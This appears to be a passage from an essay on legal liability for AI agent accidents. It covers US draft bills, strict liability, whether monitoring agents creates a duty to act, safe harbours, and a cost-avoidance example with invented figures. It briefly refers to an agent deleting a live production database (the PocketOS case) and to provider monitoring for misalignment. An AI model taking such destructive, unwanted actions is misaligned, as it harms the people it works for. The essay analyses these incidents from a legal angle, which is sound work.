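In the US, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). One Republican supports it so far, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

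On that description, the draft would help the owner of a server that someone else's malfunctioning agent had broken into. It would do less for PocketOS, which was running the agent and so isn't a third party in the usual sense. Much would depend on the definition of "unintended". The PocketOS agent issued the right command to delete a volume, so in that sense the deletion was intended, but neither Crane nor Anthropic wanted the live database gone. A definition based on what the deployer wanted would cover most malfunctions, while one based on what the developer wanted might also cover misuse, since Anthropic doesn't want criminals to use its models.

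The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has written two bills for US states to adopt. Its *Product liability model bill* (2026) would treat the most capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. Courts could hold several companies in the supply chain jointly liable, so a victim could collect full damages from one of them.

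The other is a strict liability bill, under which developers would pay even if they had been careful. It covers catastrophic harm and exempts deployers, according to Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026). It would also void any contract that makes others indemnify the developer, which would cancel promises like the one OpenAI's customers make, at least for catastrophes. Ordinary accidents, such as agents deleting files, would stay under existing law.

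*The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) argued for strict liability for developers when California was considering an earlier safety bill. Strict liability is more attractive for harm to strangers, who had no say in how anyone built or used the model, than for ordinary accidents. A deployer that could pass its losses to the developer would have less reason to limit its tokens. A court could reduce the award when the deployer had been careless, but then it would need to investigate everyone's conduct, and avoiding that is one of the main benefits of strict liability.

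### Does looking for harm create a duty to act?

A provider's lawyer might advise it not to look too closely at what customers' agents do, because a provider that never examines the traffic can argue that it couldn't have foreseen a particular accident. Any reports it writes after examining the traffic become evidence. A victim's lawyer could ask for every internal message about agents that delete things, and show the jury one from six months before the accident. If the provider looked and missed the problem, the victim's lawyer could argue that its review was careless.

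In the 1990s, online services in the US could increase their liability by moderating what users posted. Two courts considered whether services were liable for their users' defamatory posts. CompuServe, which didn't review posts, won its case in 1991. Prodigy, which removed offensive posts to keep its service suitable for families, lost in 1995 because the court decided that this made it a publisher. Companies therefore had a reason to stop moderating. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most liability for what their users post and for removing material in good faith. Section 230 probably doesn't protect a model provider from claims about text that its own model wrote, though courts haven't settled this.

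Investigating an accident can also produce evidence for the other side in a lawsuit. After the 2019 breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant write a report on what had happened. Customers suing the bank asked for the report, and in 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand it over, reasoning that the bank would have needed much the same report even without a lawsuit.

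Under US tort law, a company that takes on a safety task for others can be liable if it does the task carelessly and someone suffers harm because they relied on it. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring could raise this problem. If a customer stops checking its agent's deletions because it expects OpenAI to catch the bad ones, a missed alert leaves that customer worse off than having no monitor. The contract would limit what the customer could recover, but not a claim by someone outside the contract. A provider can reduce this risk by being frank about what its monitor misses.

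These are real reasons for caution, but staying ignorant doesn't protect a provider from liability. Negligence generally depends on what a company knew or should have known. If a reasonable provider would have noticed that its new model kept deleting live databases, a provider that avoided finding out is no better off. Providers already monitor traffic for misuse, so they would struggle to persuade a jury that monitoring was impractical.

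Courts are even harsher on companies that deliberately avoid the truth. In a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the US Supreme Court treated "willful blindness" as equivalent to knowledge. The defendant must have believed that a fact was probably true and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A provider might meet that test if it cancelled an internal study because the early results looked bad, but not if it deleted prompts because a hospital asked for zero data retention (ZDR).

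Not investigating an incident can also hurt a provider's defence. In the phone-case example, the provider's records showed that the model hadn't placed the duplicate order. Without them, the provider would have had to rely on the shop for that evidence.

The legal risk of helping also depends on the kind of help:

- **Preserving a record** adds almost no risk. If the provider expects a lawsuit, it may have to preserve the record anyway.
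- **Checking one exchange for a customer** adds a little, mainly if the provider carelessly gives a wrong answer that the customer acts on.
- **Fixing the model** adds less risk than people tend to assume. In US federal courts, a plaintiff can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the defendant was negligent before.
- **Warning a stranger** could breach a customer's confidentiality, which the provider can deal with in its terms.
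- **Finding a serious danger and doing nothing** is by far the most dangerous of these. The provider then has the knowledge, and the victim has a document that proves it.

The argument against monitoring therefore applies mostly to providers that monitor and then ignore what they find. It probably still discourages some monitoring, since a provider can't know in advance what it will find or whether it will be able to fix it.

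Lawmakers can reduce the risk that helping adds to liability by creating a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. A 2015 US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, protected companies that monitored their systems for cyber threats and shared technical details under its rules. Receiving those details didn't by itself create a duty to act. Congress gave the law an expiry date, and it was little use for accidents because it covered attacks. Under a similar clause in the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms don't lose their legal protection merely because they voluntarily look for illegal content in good faith.

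Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act in 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, the bill would protect AI developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, provided the developers publish details of their models, including known ways they fail. A developer would have to update this information within 30 days of discovering a new flaw, and would lose the protection if it missed the deadline or acted recklessly.

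Publishing known failures would help deployers a lot. But the 30-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers a flaw, so a developer that avoided looking for flaws would have less to publish and fewer deadlines to meet. The bill would also leave the professional liable, and it wouldn't cover most agents, which work for people outside those professions.

A better safe harbour for agents would protect providers when they look for dangers and warn people in good faith, but not when they find a serious danger and do nothing about it. Strict liability would solve the same problem more harshly. If a provider must pay whether or not it knew of the danger, it gains nothing from ignorance, and monitoring can only help it avoid future accidents. The EU's directive already works somewhat like this. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with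 the scientific knowledge of the time, but its own failure to look is no defence.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. An example with invented figures shows how this could work for agents.

Suppose a company runs an agent with a 1% chance each year of deleting a database, which would cost $500,000. The expected loss is $5,000 a year (0.01 × $500,000). Three companies could each take a measure to reduce this loss. The table shows each measure as if it were the only one taken.

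| Measure | Who acts | Cost per year | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay deletions so that people can undo them | Host | $50 | $4,000 | $3,950 |
| Limit each token to its purpose | Deployer | $500 | $3,500 | $3,000 |
| Review the agent's sessions | Model provider | $2,000 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |

On these figures, the host should act first. Under Hand's formula, both the host and the deployer would look careless if they did nothing, but the provider would not, because its review costs twice what it saves.

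The savings overlap, so they can't simply be added together. The delay prevents 80% of the expected loss, leaving $1,000. If limited tokens still prevent 70% of that, they save $700 and cost $500, which is only just worthwhile. The provider's review would then save 20% of the remaining $300, or $60, and cost $2,000.

Now suppose that 5,000 customers face the same risk because of the same fault in the model, and that none of them has the other two protections. Reviewing every customer's sessions would still not be worthwhile, because it would cost $10 million and save $5 million. But if the provider can find the fault by studying a few accidents and correct it in the next version, for $1 million in total, the fix would save the same $5 million. It would break even at 1,000 customers.

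This result depends on how well protected the customers already are. If all of them had deletion delays and limited tokens, the fix would save only $60 per customer, and the provider would need about 16,700 customers to justify it. A large provider may well have that many, but the case for the fix would be much less obvious.

The provider would save far less than its customers. If each of the 5,000 customers pays $6,000 a year and the contract caps damages at that amount, the provider's expected liability is at most $60 per customer, or $300,000 in total. A $1 million fix that prevents a fifth of the accidents, and so saves customers $5 million, would save the provider at most $60,000 in damages. The provider might still make the fix, because customers leave a model with a reputation for deleting databases, but the threat of lawsuits from them would have very little effect on the decision.
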